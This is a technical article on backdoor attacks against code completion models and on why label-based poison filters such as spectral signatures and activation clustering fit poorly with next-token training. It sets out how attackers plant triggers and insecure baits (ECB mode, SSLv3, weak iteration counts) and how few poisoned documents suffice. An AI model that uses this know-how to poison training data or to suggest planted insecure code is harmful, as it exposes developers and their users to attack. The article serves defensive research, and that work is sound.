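# Why backdoor defenses built around a target label fail for generative code completion

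## Code completion models and poisoned training files

Code completion is a code editor feature that suggests how to continue the line or block at the cursor. Modern completion tools run on language models, which developers train largely on source code from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. Anyone can publish code there, so an attacker can publish files that train a model to make harmful suggestions, such as weak encryption. A developer who collects public code in bulk may then include those files in the training data. Security researchers call this data poisoning. If the model makes the harmful suggestions only in situations the attacker chose and otherwise works normally, they call it a backdoor.

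One defense is to search the training data for the planted files and remove them. Researchers designed the best-known filters for classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bird" or "cat". In the standard backdoor attack on a classifier, the attacker puts a small mark on some training pictures and gives them all the same wrong label, called the target label. The trained model then assigns that label to any picture with the mark. A filter can search the pictures in that class for ones that don't belong. Code completion has no list of classes and so no target label, which makes it unclear where such a filter should look. How much this matters depends on what a completion model learns from a file and what an attacker puts into one.

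### Training on text that is its own answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words and, in code, may also be brackets, keywords or pieces of variable names. At every position t in a file, the model computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model to make the token that actually follows more probable. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, defines the label at each position as the token that comes next.

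A file of 1,000 tokens yields 999 training examples. In each one, the model predicts the next token and the file supplies the correct answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes this kind of training as self-supervised because the data provide implicit labels and no person writes any.

During training, the right completion is whatever the programmer typed, and nobody reviews the programmer's choice. If a programmer sets up the AES cipher in CBC mode, the right answer for the mode is CBC, but if the programmer typed ECB, a much weaker choice, the right answer is ECB. A file containing ECB that an attacker publishes is therefore a consistent training example of insecure code, with no wrong label like "bird" on a picture of a plane.

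Editors today also use fill-in-the-middle completion, where the model sees the code on both sides of the cursor and predicts the missing piece. *Green AI* (2026), a study of the energy cost of completion models, distinguishes this from left-to-right completion, where the model sees only the code before the cursor. To train a model to fill in the middle, developers cut a file into a beginning, a middle and an end and have the model reproduce the middle. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a recent code model, used a fill-in-the-middle ratio of 0.5 in its regular pretraining phase. This kind of training changes how much context the model has, but the answer it learns to produce is still whatever the file contains.

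### Triggers and baits

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020; published at USENIX Security 2021) showed that an attacker can backdoor a code completion model by poisoning its training files. The team tested the attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with a little over 100 million parameters, and Pythia, a smaller recurrent network that Microsoft had deployed in Visual Studio. They trained their own versions of both on 2,800 popular Python repositories. Current code models are far larger, so the paper's percentages don't show how well the same attack would work today. The attack's design is still relevant because next-token prediction remains the basic training task.

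Two terms from the paper recur throughout the literature. The trigger is the context in which the attacker wants the planted behavior to appear. The bait is the insecure completion that the attacker wants the model to suggest there. Schuster and colleagues tried three baits:

- ECB mode for encryption. ECB cuts the text into blocks and encrypts each block separately, so two identical blocks come out identical and an eavesdropper can see the repetition.
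- SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that secures web connections. Known attacks on it let someone in the middle of the connection steal login credentials.
- Too few iterations in password-based encryption. The software derives a key by hashing the password many times over, and the repetition slows down anyone guessing passwords. The 2010 guidance that the paper cites asks for at least 1,000 rounds.

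All three are options that honest programmers sometimes choose. SSLv3 was the default in some of Python's interfaces until 2016 and still appears in older code. Any large corpus will contain these baits even if no attacker planted them, so a search for them will find a good deal of ordinary bad code.

The triggers are ordinary too. In the usual image backdoor, the attacker marks the picture again at the moment of use, so the mark can be as odd as the attacker likes. Vassilev and colleagues write in their glossary that a trigger of this kind must be rare in normal operation, or users would notice. Someone who poisons a completion model cannot edit the victim's prompt, so the trigger must be something the victim will write unprompted. Schuster and colleagues used the places where developers make a security decision, such as the choice of an encryption mode. Only about 2% of the repositories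 in their training corpus contained code that selects an AES mode, but such code is ordinary and appears in clean files as well as poisoned ones.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) covers triggerless poisoning, which doesn't depend on a special context. The attacker replaces secure code with vulnerable code that does the same job and adds no marker to the input.

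### Poisoned data and poisoned models

A poisoned file is a training file that an attacker planted to change what the model learns. The poisoning rate, written ε, is the share of poisoned files in the set under examination. The same 100 poisoned files make up 1% of a corpus of 10,000 files but 20% of a subset of 500 that contains them all.

In data poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the training files. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, for instance by training it further on planted files. Schuster and colleagues tested both. For model poisoning, they had in mind an attacker who controls the editor plugin that contains the model or the server on which a company trains it. Filtering the training corpus addresses only data poisoning, because the corpus may be clean when someone tampers with the finished model.

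The poisoning rate ε can be very small. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size tested to a similar degree, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. These models were not code autocompleters, and it is uncertain how far the number carries over. If the pattern holds for code, ε shrinks as the corpus grows while the attack stays equally strong, and a filter has to find the same few poisoned files among many more clean ones.

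### Attacking everyone, or one repository

Schuster and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which try to make the model suggest the bait to every user who reaches the trigger, from targeted attacks, which try to do so only in the files of one repository, company or developer. The model can recognize those files by text typical of them, such as the name of an internal module.

In a targeted attack, many of the planted files contain good code. If every planted file chose ECB as the encryption mode, the model would learn to suggest ECB everywhere. So the attacker plants some files in which ECB follows text typical of the target, and others in which that text is absent and a secure mode appears. The target's text is the only thing that reliably separates the two kinds, so training ties the insecure suggestion to it. Some attacks, including untargeted ones, also used another set of files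 with unrelated uses of the same library. Without these, the model might suggest the insecure option or its secure counterpart at every mention of the library, and become noticeably worse at completing other code that uses it. Most experiments used 800 files of each kind, so a poisoning set ranged from 800 to 2,400 files.

A scanner for insecure code won't flag a planted file whose completion is secure. The file is still poisoned under the definition above, since the attacker planted it to shape what the model learns, but left in the corpus on its own it would do little harm and might even help. The filter's score therefore depends on whether an experiment counts such files as poisoned.

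### What data poisoning did to GPT-2

Schuster and colleagues measured the untargeted attack on 1,500 files that the model had not trained on. They inserted a line that called for the security choice and recorded how often the bait was the top suggestion. For the targeted attack, they compared files from the target repositories with files from elsewhere. The table gives the results for GPT-2 after data poisoning, as percentages before and after the attack.

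| Bait | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, inside the target | Targeted attack, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 0.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 49.5 | 0.0 → 22.0 |
| SSLv3 | 2.2 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 46.3 | 3.7 → 25.0 |
| Too few iterations | 0.6 → 77.4 | 0.0 → 37.7 | 0.3 → 25.4 |

The jump from 0% to 100% for ECB was measured in a simulated editor that first works out which completions are possible and then has the model rank them, so ECB only had to beat the other attributes of the AES library, not the whole vocabulary. The clean GPT-2 already had ECB among its top five suggestions in every test file, and the attack moved it to the top. GPT-2 was also easier to attack than Pythia. The same untargeted data poisoning never made ECB Pythia's first suggestion, though it made SSLv3 the first suggestion in 39.5% of cases.

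Targeting only partly worked. ECB was the top suggestion in about half of the cases inside the target repositories, but also in 22% of cases outside them. Model poisoning was much more selective, with ECB ranked first in 73.6% of cases inside the target and 0.3% elsewhere.

Poisoning barely changed general accuracy. On a benchmark of ordinary completions, the developer's actual choice was among the top five suggestions 92.7% of the time for the clean GPT-2 and 92.6% to 92.9% of the time for the poisoned models, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have had no reason to suspect an attack. The damage did show on a much narrower test, which asked for other attributes of the two attacked libraries, but a developer would have to suspect those libraries already to run it. On that test, the rate at which the first suggestion was correct fell, on average, from 41% to 29% for the SSL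 library and from 60% to 50% for AES.

The team also ran two poison filters on the planted files and found the filters largely ineffective. They tried to repair the poisoned models by pruning and retraining them, which weakened the attack but reduced accuracy somewhat.

### The steps of a filter, and how to score them

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, set out a filtering procedure for image classifiers that later studies of code models took over. It shows the order of the task:

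1. Form groups. A group is the set of examples within which the filter looks for outliers. Tran and colleagues put all images with the same label into one group.
2. Compute representations. Run each example through a model and record the model's internal activations as a vector. Tran and colleagues use a model that they have trained on the suspect data, backdoor included.
3. Score each example by how far its vector stands out from the rest of its group.
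4. Remove the examples with the highest scores. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times as many as they think an attacker could have planted.
5. Retrain a fresh model on what remains.
6. Check the new model: does the trigger still bring out the planted behavior, and is ordinary accuracy intact?

Step 4 requires a guess at ε, the poisoning rate. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) argue that a real defender is unlikely to know this rate, and they prefer to discard a fixed share of the data without assuming one.

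Three measures describe how well a filter removes poisoned files. An example with invented counts shows how they differ. Suppose an attacker planted 100 of the 10,000 files in a corpus, and a filter removes 150 files.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Clean files | 80 | 9,820 | 9,900 |
| All files | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned files that the filter removes, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of clean files that it removes, here 80 of 9,900, or 0.8%. The false discovery rate is the share of removed files that were clean, here 80 of 150, or 53%. The last two rates count the same 80 mistakes but divide by different totals, so the same filter looks excellent by one and poor by the other. Some papers on code models report the false discovery rate as the "false positive rate", so a reader comparing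 two filters has to check which total each study divided by. Removing 150 files when only 100 are poisoned also means that at least 50 clean files are removed, even if the filter catches every poisoned one.

None of these numbers shows whether the backdoor survived. That requires the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts or completions that give the attacker's output, measured on the retrained model in step 6. Le and colleagues found that recall correlates only weakly with this rate. Their experiments on a code summarization model suggest one reason. Without any defense, a poisoning rate of 1% was enough for a 100% attack success rate. If the poisoning rate is 5%, a filter that removes four out of five poisoned files still leaves about 1%.

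Many studies still stop after measuring recall because step 6 requires a full training run for every filter setting. Le and colleagues needed 1,260 hours on high-end GPUs to test 252 combinations of attack and filter settings, even though their models were small.

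## How poison filters use the class label in a classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the classic image backdoor in *BadNets*. They started with a small network that correctly classified 99.5% of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. They added a small mark, as little as one bright pixel in a corner, to copies of some training images and gave those copies a false label. After training on the mixture, the network's error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than before, but it gave the false label to more than 99.9% of marked digits for each of the 90 combinations of true digit and false label.

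The team then backdoored a detector of US traffic signs, using a mark about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector misclassified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed close to the original detector's. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

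An attacker can also mark images from several classes and give them all the same target label. Most images in the target class still belong there, and the model recognizes them by what they show. It has learned to put the mislabeled ones in the class because of the mark. Two filters from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, search the model's activations for this difference.

### Spectral signatures, step by step

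The filter of Tran and colleagues handles one label at a time. For a label with n training examples, whose representations are R(x₁) to R(xₙ), they:

1. Compute the average representation R̂ and subtract it from every R(xᵢ).
2. Stack the centered vectors into a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the group varies most.
3. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², the square of its distance from the average along v.
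4. Remove the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores.

The procedure covers every label because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose, so it discards many clean images. CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Tran and colleagues used, has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images in any class removes 750 images from each, or 7,500 in all. If the attacker poisoned only one class, at least 7,000 of those are clean, a false discovery rate of at least 93%. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by first working out which label is the target and then filtering only that class.

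### How a minority changes the main direction of variation

The filter works if v points from the clean examples toward the poisoned ones. Whether v points that way depends on the group's covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the group varies in each direction.

Let the clean examples have mean μ_clean and covariance Σ_clean, and let the poisoned ones have mean μ_poison and covariance Σ_poison. If a fraction ε of the group is poisoned and Δ = μ_poison − μ_clean, the mean of the whole group is μ_clean + εΔ. Relative to the group mean, the clean mean is at −εΔ and the poisoned mean is at (1−ε)Δ.

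Around the group mean, the clean examples have a spread of Σ_clean + ε²ΔΔᵀ and the poisoned ones a spread of Σ_poison + (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting these by 1−ε and ε gives

Σ = (1−ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + [(1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)²]ΔΔᵀ.

The bracket equals ε(1−ε)(ε + 1 − ε), which is just ε(1−ε), so

Σ = (1−ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The ΔΔᵀ term comes from the gap between the two populations' means. It adds variance ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ and none in directions perpendicular to it.

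Suppose we mix 500 poisoned examples with 5,000 clean ones, so ε = 500/5,500 = 1/11. Suppose also that neither population has variance above σ² in any direction, and that their means are 5σ apart. The difference in means then adds (1/11)(10/11)(25σ²) ≈ 2.07σ² of variance along Δ. Variation within the populations contributes at most σ² in any direction, so v must have a large component along Δ.

If the ordinary variance is σ² in every direction, v is parallel to Δ. Poisoned examples then score about 21.7σ² on average, and clean ones about 1.2σ². If both populations are also normally distributed, a cutoff at 2.5σ from the group mean along v flags about 98% of the poisoned examples and about 2% of the clean ones.

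Tran and colleagues prove a more general condition. They call two populations ε-spectrally separable if some cutoff distance t along v meets two requirements: fewer than a share ε of the clean examples lie farther than t from the group mean, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples lie closer. For ε below 1/2, this holds whenever

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

For a large enough finite sample, the 6 becomes a 10, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 9/10.

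The example above doesn't meet this condition. With ε = 1/11, the squared gap must be at least 66σ², so the gap must be about 8.1σ instead of 5σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and is therefore loose for well-behaved ones, and Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary. The ε in the denominator matters more than the 6, since at a poisoning rate of 1% the same guarantee requires a gap of about 24.5σ.

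### When another direction varies more

In real representations, clean examples vary much more in some directions than in others. If they vary little along Δ and a lot along an unrelated direction, v points in the unrelated direction and the scores don't help identify poisoned examples. Hayase and colleagues found that this is common in real data and caused spectral signatures to fail under most of the attacks they tested.

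One experiment used a single-pixel mark on CIFAR-10. With 512 or more poisoned images in the target class, the spectral signatures filter removed the backdoor completely. With 64 to 256, the filter removed clean images instead, and the retrained model gave the attacker's label more often than a model trained with no filter. The attack was already dangerous in that range, with a 63% success rate at 125 poisoned images.

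SPECTRE, their improved filter, estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with statistical methods that tolerate a minority of outliers. It then rescales the representations so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction, which makes a small shift along Δ visible. It removed the backdoor at every poison count in the same experiment. However, the estimate needs a lot of data, and each class had only 5,000 images for representations with 4,096 dimensions. The team therefore had to project the data onto far fewer dimensions, and the filter could fail completely if they chose the wrong number. SPECTRE still filters within a single class.

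### What spectral signatures removed from image classes

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000 clean images. They call these rates 5% and 10%, as percentages of the clean images alone. The table shows three of their attacks. Its last column shows how often a model trained on clean data mislabels marked images as the target class.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean-trained model |
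|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The filter missed the most images in the attack on birds with 250 poisoned images, where its recall was 77%. The backdoor still disappeared, because the 57 poisoned images that remained were too few to sustain it. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93% throughout.

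The activations behave as the covariance formula predicts. When Tran and colleagues added marked planes to the bird class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding marked cars to the cat class raised the largest value from 1,017 to 1,884.

A natural class may also contain distinct groups unrelated to an attack. To test whether the filter still works on such a class, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with marked cars. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Cats and dogs are fairly similar, however. One of the paper's conference reviewers remained unconvinced after their reply because they had not tested the filter on strongly divided classes or on harmless outliers.

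### Activation clustering, step by step

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the same idea, that clean and poisoned examples get the same label for different reasons. Their procedure splits each class in two:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
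3. Sort the activations by class. The written description uses the training label and the pseudocode uses the class that the model predicts, but these coincide once the model has learned its training labels.
4. Reduce each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a method that finds statistically independent factors in the data. Distances between points become less informative in very high dimensions, so clustering works better after this step.
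5. Split each class into two clusters with 2-means. This algorithm places two centers, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its examples and repeats.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

Step 6 is necessary because 2-means always returns two clusters, even for an unpoisoned class. Chen and colleagues propose three automatic tests and compare them on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version.

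In exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. Let l be the number of examples the model assigns to their labeled class, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. The cluster is considered legitimate if l/p is above a threshold, by default 1, and poisoned if it is below. A model that has never trained on the marked stop signs in the speed limit class will mostly classify them as stop signs, so the test also shows which class the poison came from. The ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for the clean ones. Chen and colleagues consider this their best test, although it requires an extra training run. It cannot work without a list of classes, because l and p are both counts of class predictions.

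The size test takes less computation. In the experiments, 2-means separated poisoned from clean examples more than 99% of the time, so a class with 15% poison splits into roughly 85% and 15%. Clean classes usually split closer to the middle. A defender who believes an attacker can poison at most a certain share of any class can therefore treat a cluster smaller than that share as suspect. The test becomes unreliable when much of a class is poisoned. A class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, and two of the clean digit classes split 70/30.

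The silhouette score measures how much closer the examples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means two clusters describe the class well, which suggests poison. Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. No clean class scored above 0.11, and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two scored only 0.10 and 0.09. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison. If the defender has trusted data, Chen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold using clean data from the same class, so this test also uses the label.

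A person can also inspect the clusters. Chen and colleagues extracted the main topic words from each cluster of movie reviews labeled "negative". The large cluster, with 4,798 reviews, contained words such as "bad", "dull" and "minut" (a shortened form of "minute"). The small one, with 479, contained the attacker's marker along with "good", "fun" and "funni". The positive words are suspicious only because the reviews are labeled negative, so this is a simple check of whether the text matches its label.

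### What activation clustering found in images and text

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of every digit class, and clustering separated clean from poisoned examples with 99.97% accuracy. On traffic signs, the accuracy was 100% at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. They could not test the method on traffic signs at rates of 10% or below because the model did not learn the backdoor.

They also tested the filter on movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The attack added a marker to positive reviews and relabeled them as negative, so that poisoned reviews made up 10% of the negative class. Clustering again separated the poisoned reviews from the real negative ones with 100% accuracy. The filter can therefore work on text, at least when each text has one of two labels and the attacker has moved some texts to the wrong one.

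The method also worked when both the clean and the poisoned parts of a class contained several populations. The team merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s, and accuracy was 99.9%. Accuracy was 100% on a varied class of warning signs poisoned with both stop signs and speed limit signs.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to what the model learned from the labels. Marked 4s still resemble other 4s, which the model must distinguish from the merged class, so their activations end up near those of ordinary 4s. After the merger, training did not require the model to tell 7s, 8s and 9s apart, and their activations were much less distinct from one another.

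Later results were less consistent. The 2021 survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that 2-means separates the poisoned samples perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the mark is easy to see. It also cites work by Xiang and colleagues in which 2-means failed in many cases, including one with a single-pixel mark on CIFAR-10.

### Where the label enters

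Both filters use the label well before anyone decides which examples to remove. It enters at five points:

- **Training the representation.** A classifier learns to pick up the mark because the mark predicts the label. This amplifies a signal that is weak in the raw data. Tran and colleagues found nothing when they applied their filter directly to the pixels. Chen and colleagues clustered raw MNIST images and got 58.6% accuracy, against 99.97% for activations.
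- **Forming the group.** Both filters compare an example only with others of its class. The software reflects this: in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison*, an open-source module that includes activation clustering, the base class for all poison filters takes the training labels as an input. Le and colleagues print the same loop over class labels in their version for code models, although they tested it on code summarization, a task without classes.
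- **Making the poison a large enough minority.** The label puts 500 poisoned images in a group of 5,500, where they make up 9.1%. In the whole training set of 50,500 images they would make up only 1%, and with a gap of 5σ they would add 0.25σ² along Δ instead of 2.07σ². The ten classes also differ from one another, which adds variation unrelated to the poison.
- **Naming the guilty cluster.** Exclusionary reclassification compares an example's label with the class that a new model assigns to it. It works because the attacker has mislabeled the example. Hayase and colleagues also describe poisoned images that a person would accept as correctly labeled, and such images give the test much less to go on.
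- **Repairing the model and checking the repair.** A wrong class label has a right one to replace it. On MNIST with 33% poison, Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned images their original labels and continued training, and the model converged after 14 passes over those images, against 80 passes over the full data when they trained from scratch. The error rate for each digit, on clean and poisoned images together, fell from between 31% and 35% to at most 1.6%. The label also defines success in the final check, since researchers count how many marked images still receive the target label. In one attack on the cat class, that share was 8.3% after filtering. A clean-trained model made the same mistake on 8.0% of the marked images, so there was no sign that the backdoor had survived.

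Poison filters require a set of classes and enough poison in at least one of them, so they can work even when an attack has more than one target label. Gu and colleagues ran an attack in which every marked digit received the label of the next digit, making all ten classes targets, and more than 99% of the marked digits received the attacker's label. Chen and colleagues used the same scheme in their MNIST tests and still found the poison, because 10% of each class was poisoned. A single target label makes the poison easier to find because it puts all of it in one class, whereas 500 poisoned images spread evenly over ten classes would put only 50 in each, about 1% of the class.

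## Choosing the group to search when code has no classes

Filters for poisoned images group the data by label, but a code corpus has no labels. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022), a paper on image attacks, calls activation clustering unsuitable for self-supervised learning for this reason. A defender could instead search the whole corpus, all places that share a next token, all files that call one library function, or clusters that an algorithm finds in the data. To work as well as a class, the chosen group has to collect the poisoned files so that they make up a sizeable minority of it, and exclude variation unrelated to the attack.

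### The whole corpus

Putting every file into one group requires no knowledge of the attack. The group is certain to contain the poisoned files, but it also contains all the clean ones.

Suppose an attacker plants 800 insecure files, the number in most experiments by Schuster and colleagues, and the corpus then holds 800,000 files. The poisoning rate ε is 0.001. Keep the gap of 5σ between clean and poisoned means from the image example. The variance that the poison adds along Δ, the line between the two means, is

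ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² = 0.001 × 0.999 × 25σ² ≈ 0.025σ².

The same gap added 2.07σ² of variance in the image class. For the poison to add σ², which is as much variance as the files already have, the gap would have to be about 32σ. The separation condition of Tran and colleagues, which guarantees success, requires about 77σ.

All of this is derived, and it assumes the 5σ gap from the image example. A real backdoor may produce a larger or smaller gap. With a 5σ gap, if clean files have 2.5% more variance in some unrelated direction than along Δ, the main direction of variation v points there instead, which hides the poison. In the image class, an unrelated direction would need about three times the variance along Δ to do that.

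Chance alone can produce a difference of 2.5%. Even if a population has variance σ² in every direction, a finite sample from it will vary more in some directions than in others. With n examples in d dimensions, the largest sample variance is about σ²(1 + √(d/n))². The activations of the smallest GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, so for 800,000 files this is 1.06σ², more than the 1.025σ² that the poisoned corpus has along Δ. In this idealized case, v would be essentially random.

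Real code is far from this ideal. A corpus mixes programming languages, long and short files, and thousands of projects with their own frameworks and naming habits. Even after Schuster and colleagues limited their corpus to Python and dropped files of extreme size, the remaining files ranged from 50 to 10,000 nodes in the syntax tree, the structure a parser builds from code. In a pooled corpus, v will most likely reflect language, length or project style. Files unusual in those respects, such as a very long configuration file or a program in a rare language, would then get the highest scores.

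The removal step would also discard many clean files at this scale. Le and colleagues discard 10% or 15% of the data in their experiments, where the lowest poisoning rate is 1%. Discarding 10% of this corpus would remove 80,000 files, at least 99% of them clean even if the filter caught every planted one.

The filter did better in one experiment than the calculation above suggests. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) applied spectral signatures to the training data of completion models with 350 million parameters. Clean and poisoned scores overlapped, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean samples. Yet for every attack but one, using the scores to discard 2% of the data removed more than half of the poisoned samples, while discarding 2% at random would have removed about 2% of them. The poisoned samples must therefore have stood out more, or made up a larger share,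 than in the example above. Whether removing half is enough depends on how many poisoned files an attack needs.

### How few poisoned files an attack needs

Souly and colleagues found that, for simple backdoors, an attacker needs to control a roughly fixed number of documents, so the share of the corpus they need, ε, shrinks as corpora grow.

They pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the smallest model saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran all 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72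 models in total.

The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

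Two experiments that used less compute showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the rate had very little effect on the attack's success, which depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

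None of these backdoors involved insecure code. The later training that turns a language model into an assistant removed the pretraining backdoors, and continued training on clean data gradually weakened the language switch.

Later work suggests that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on poisoned web text, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that run terminal commands. The poison taught the models to run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. Each agent had 32 attempts per prompt, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt produced a malicious command. In single runs with their largest model (4 billion parameters), the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts when 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned and on 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. With 250 documents,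 it failed in all five settings they tried. The low figures are noisy, since 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant subtle vulnerabilities, fitted to each program, as durably as a fixed command.

An insecure suggestion is in some ways more like a preference between two plausible answers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that favors one of two named entities. A clean model with 65 million parameters preferred the favored entity 55.3% of the time. Poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens raised this by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points, with no sharp threshold. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the gains shrank to 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. The poison's share and count rise together in a corpus of fixed size, so we can't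 tell from these results which of the two matters.

Clean data can even strengthen an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples and then on the same examples mixed with growing amounts of clean data. The more clean data was added, the more often the model answered in German when a prompt contained a certain name. It never did so when trained for as many steps on the poisoned examples alone. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all were poisoned. An attacker could only poison a far smaller share of a web-scale corpus, but the results show that adding clean data doesn't reliably dilute a backdoor.

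Extra clean data does reliably dilute the signal that a pooled filter uses. If m poisoned files are enough to plant a backdoor in a corpus of N files, then ε = m/N. The gap needed to add a variance of σ² is about σ/√ε = σ√(N/m), so for a fixed m, a corpus 100 times larger needs a gap ten times wider. The table applies this formula to the earlier examples and to the corpora of Souly and colleagues. The last two rows treat the share of poisoned tokens as the share of poisoned files. Every figure in the last two columns is derived.

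| Group | ε | Variance added by a 5σ gap | Gap that adds σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image class, 500 poisoned of 5,500 | 0.091 | 2.07σ² | 3.5σ |
| Code corpus, 800 poisoned of 800,000 | 0.001 | 0.025σ² | 32σ |
| 250 documents, 600-million-parameter model | 0.000035 | 0.0009σ² | 169σ |
| 250 documents, 13-billion-parameter model | 0.0000016 | 0.00004σ² | 787σ |

No one should expect gaps of hundreds of standard deviations, so a defender with a large corpus needs a smaller group.

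### Places that share a next token

In code, the next token at each position is something like a label. A defender could group all positions that precede the same token and run the filter on each group. The defender doesn't need to know the bait, because they can go through the entire vocabulary. The Pythia completion model that Schuster and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 47,000 tokens, which means 47,000 groups, compared with ten in CIFAR-10.

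If the vocabulary has a single token for the ECB option, all the planted insecure lines land in one group with the clean uses of ECB. The poison is then no longer rare and may even be the majority, since only about 56 repositories in the training corpus of Schuster and colleagues contained code that selects an AES mode. Unless those repositories used ECB hundreds of times, 800 planted files would outnumber the clean ones. The condition of Tran and colleagues covers only groups in which the poison is a minority, and a filter that removes the smaller population would remove clean code.

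Other baits are harder to group by token. GPT-2 splits text into fragments, and a fragment of an option's name may also appear in many unrelated words. The bait in the attack on password-based encryption is a low iteration count, and small numbers are common in ordinary code as list positions, sizes and version numbers. A group built around such a token would again be diluted by unrelated code.

Even a clean grouping lacks the mismatch between label and content that exposes poison in a classifier's training data. The bird class contains birds and mislabeled planes, and the two look different even without the attacker's mark. In the ECB group, every line really does select ECB. Only the preceding code can distinguish the planted lines, and Schuster and colleagues placed theirs in ordinary repository files.

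The defender also has to decide how to remove the flagged data, because the filter now flags positions rather than whole files. Suppose it flags 1% of all positions and the flags fall independently. A file of 1,000 tokens has 999 positions to predict, so the chance that it contains no flag is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.004%. Dropping every file with a flag would nearly empty the corpus. The defender could instead keep the files and exclude only the flagged positions from the training loss, so that the model still reads those tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. That would lose 1% of the training signal, most of it clean.

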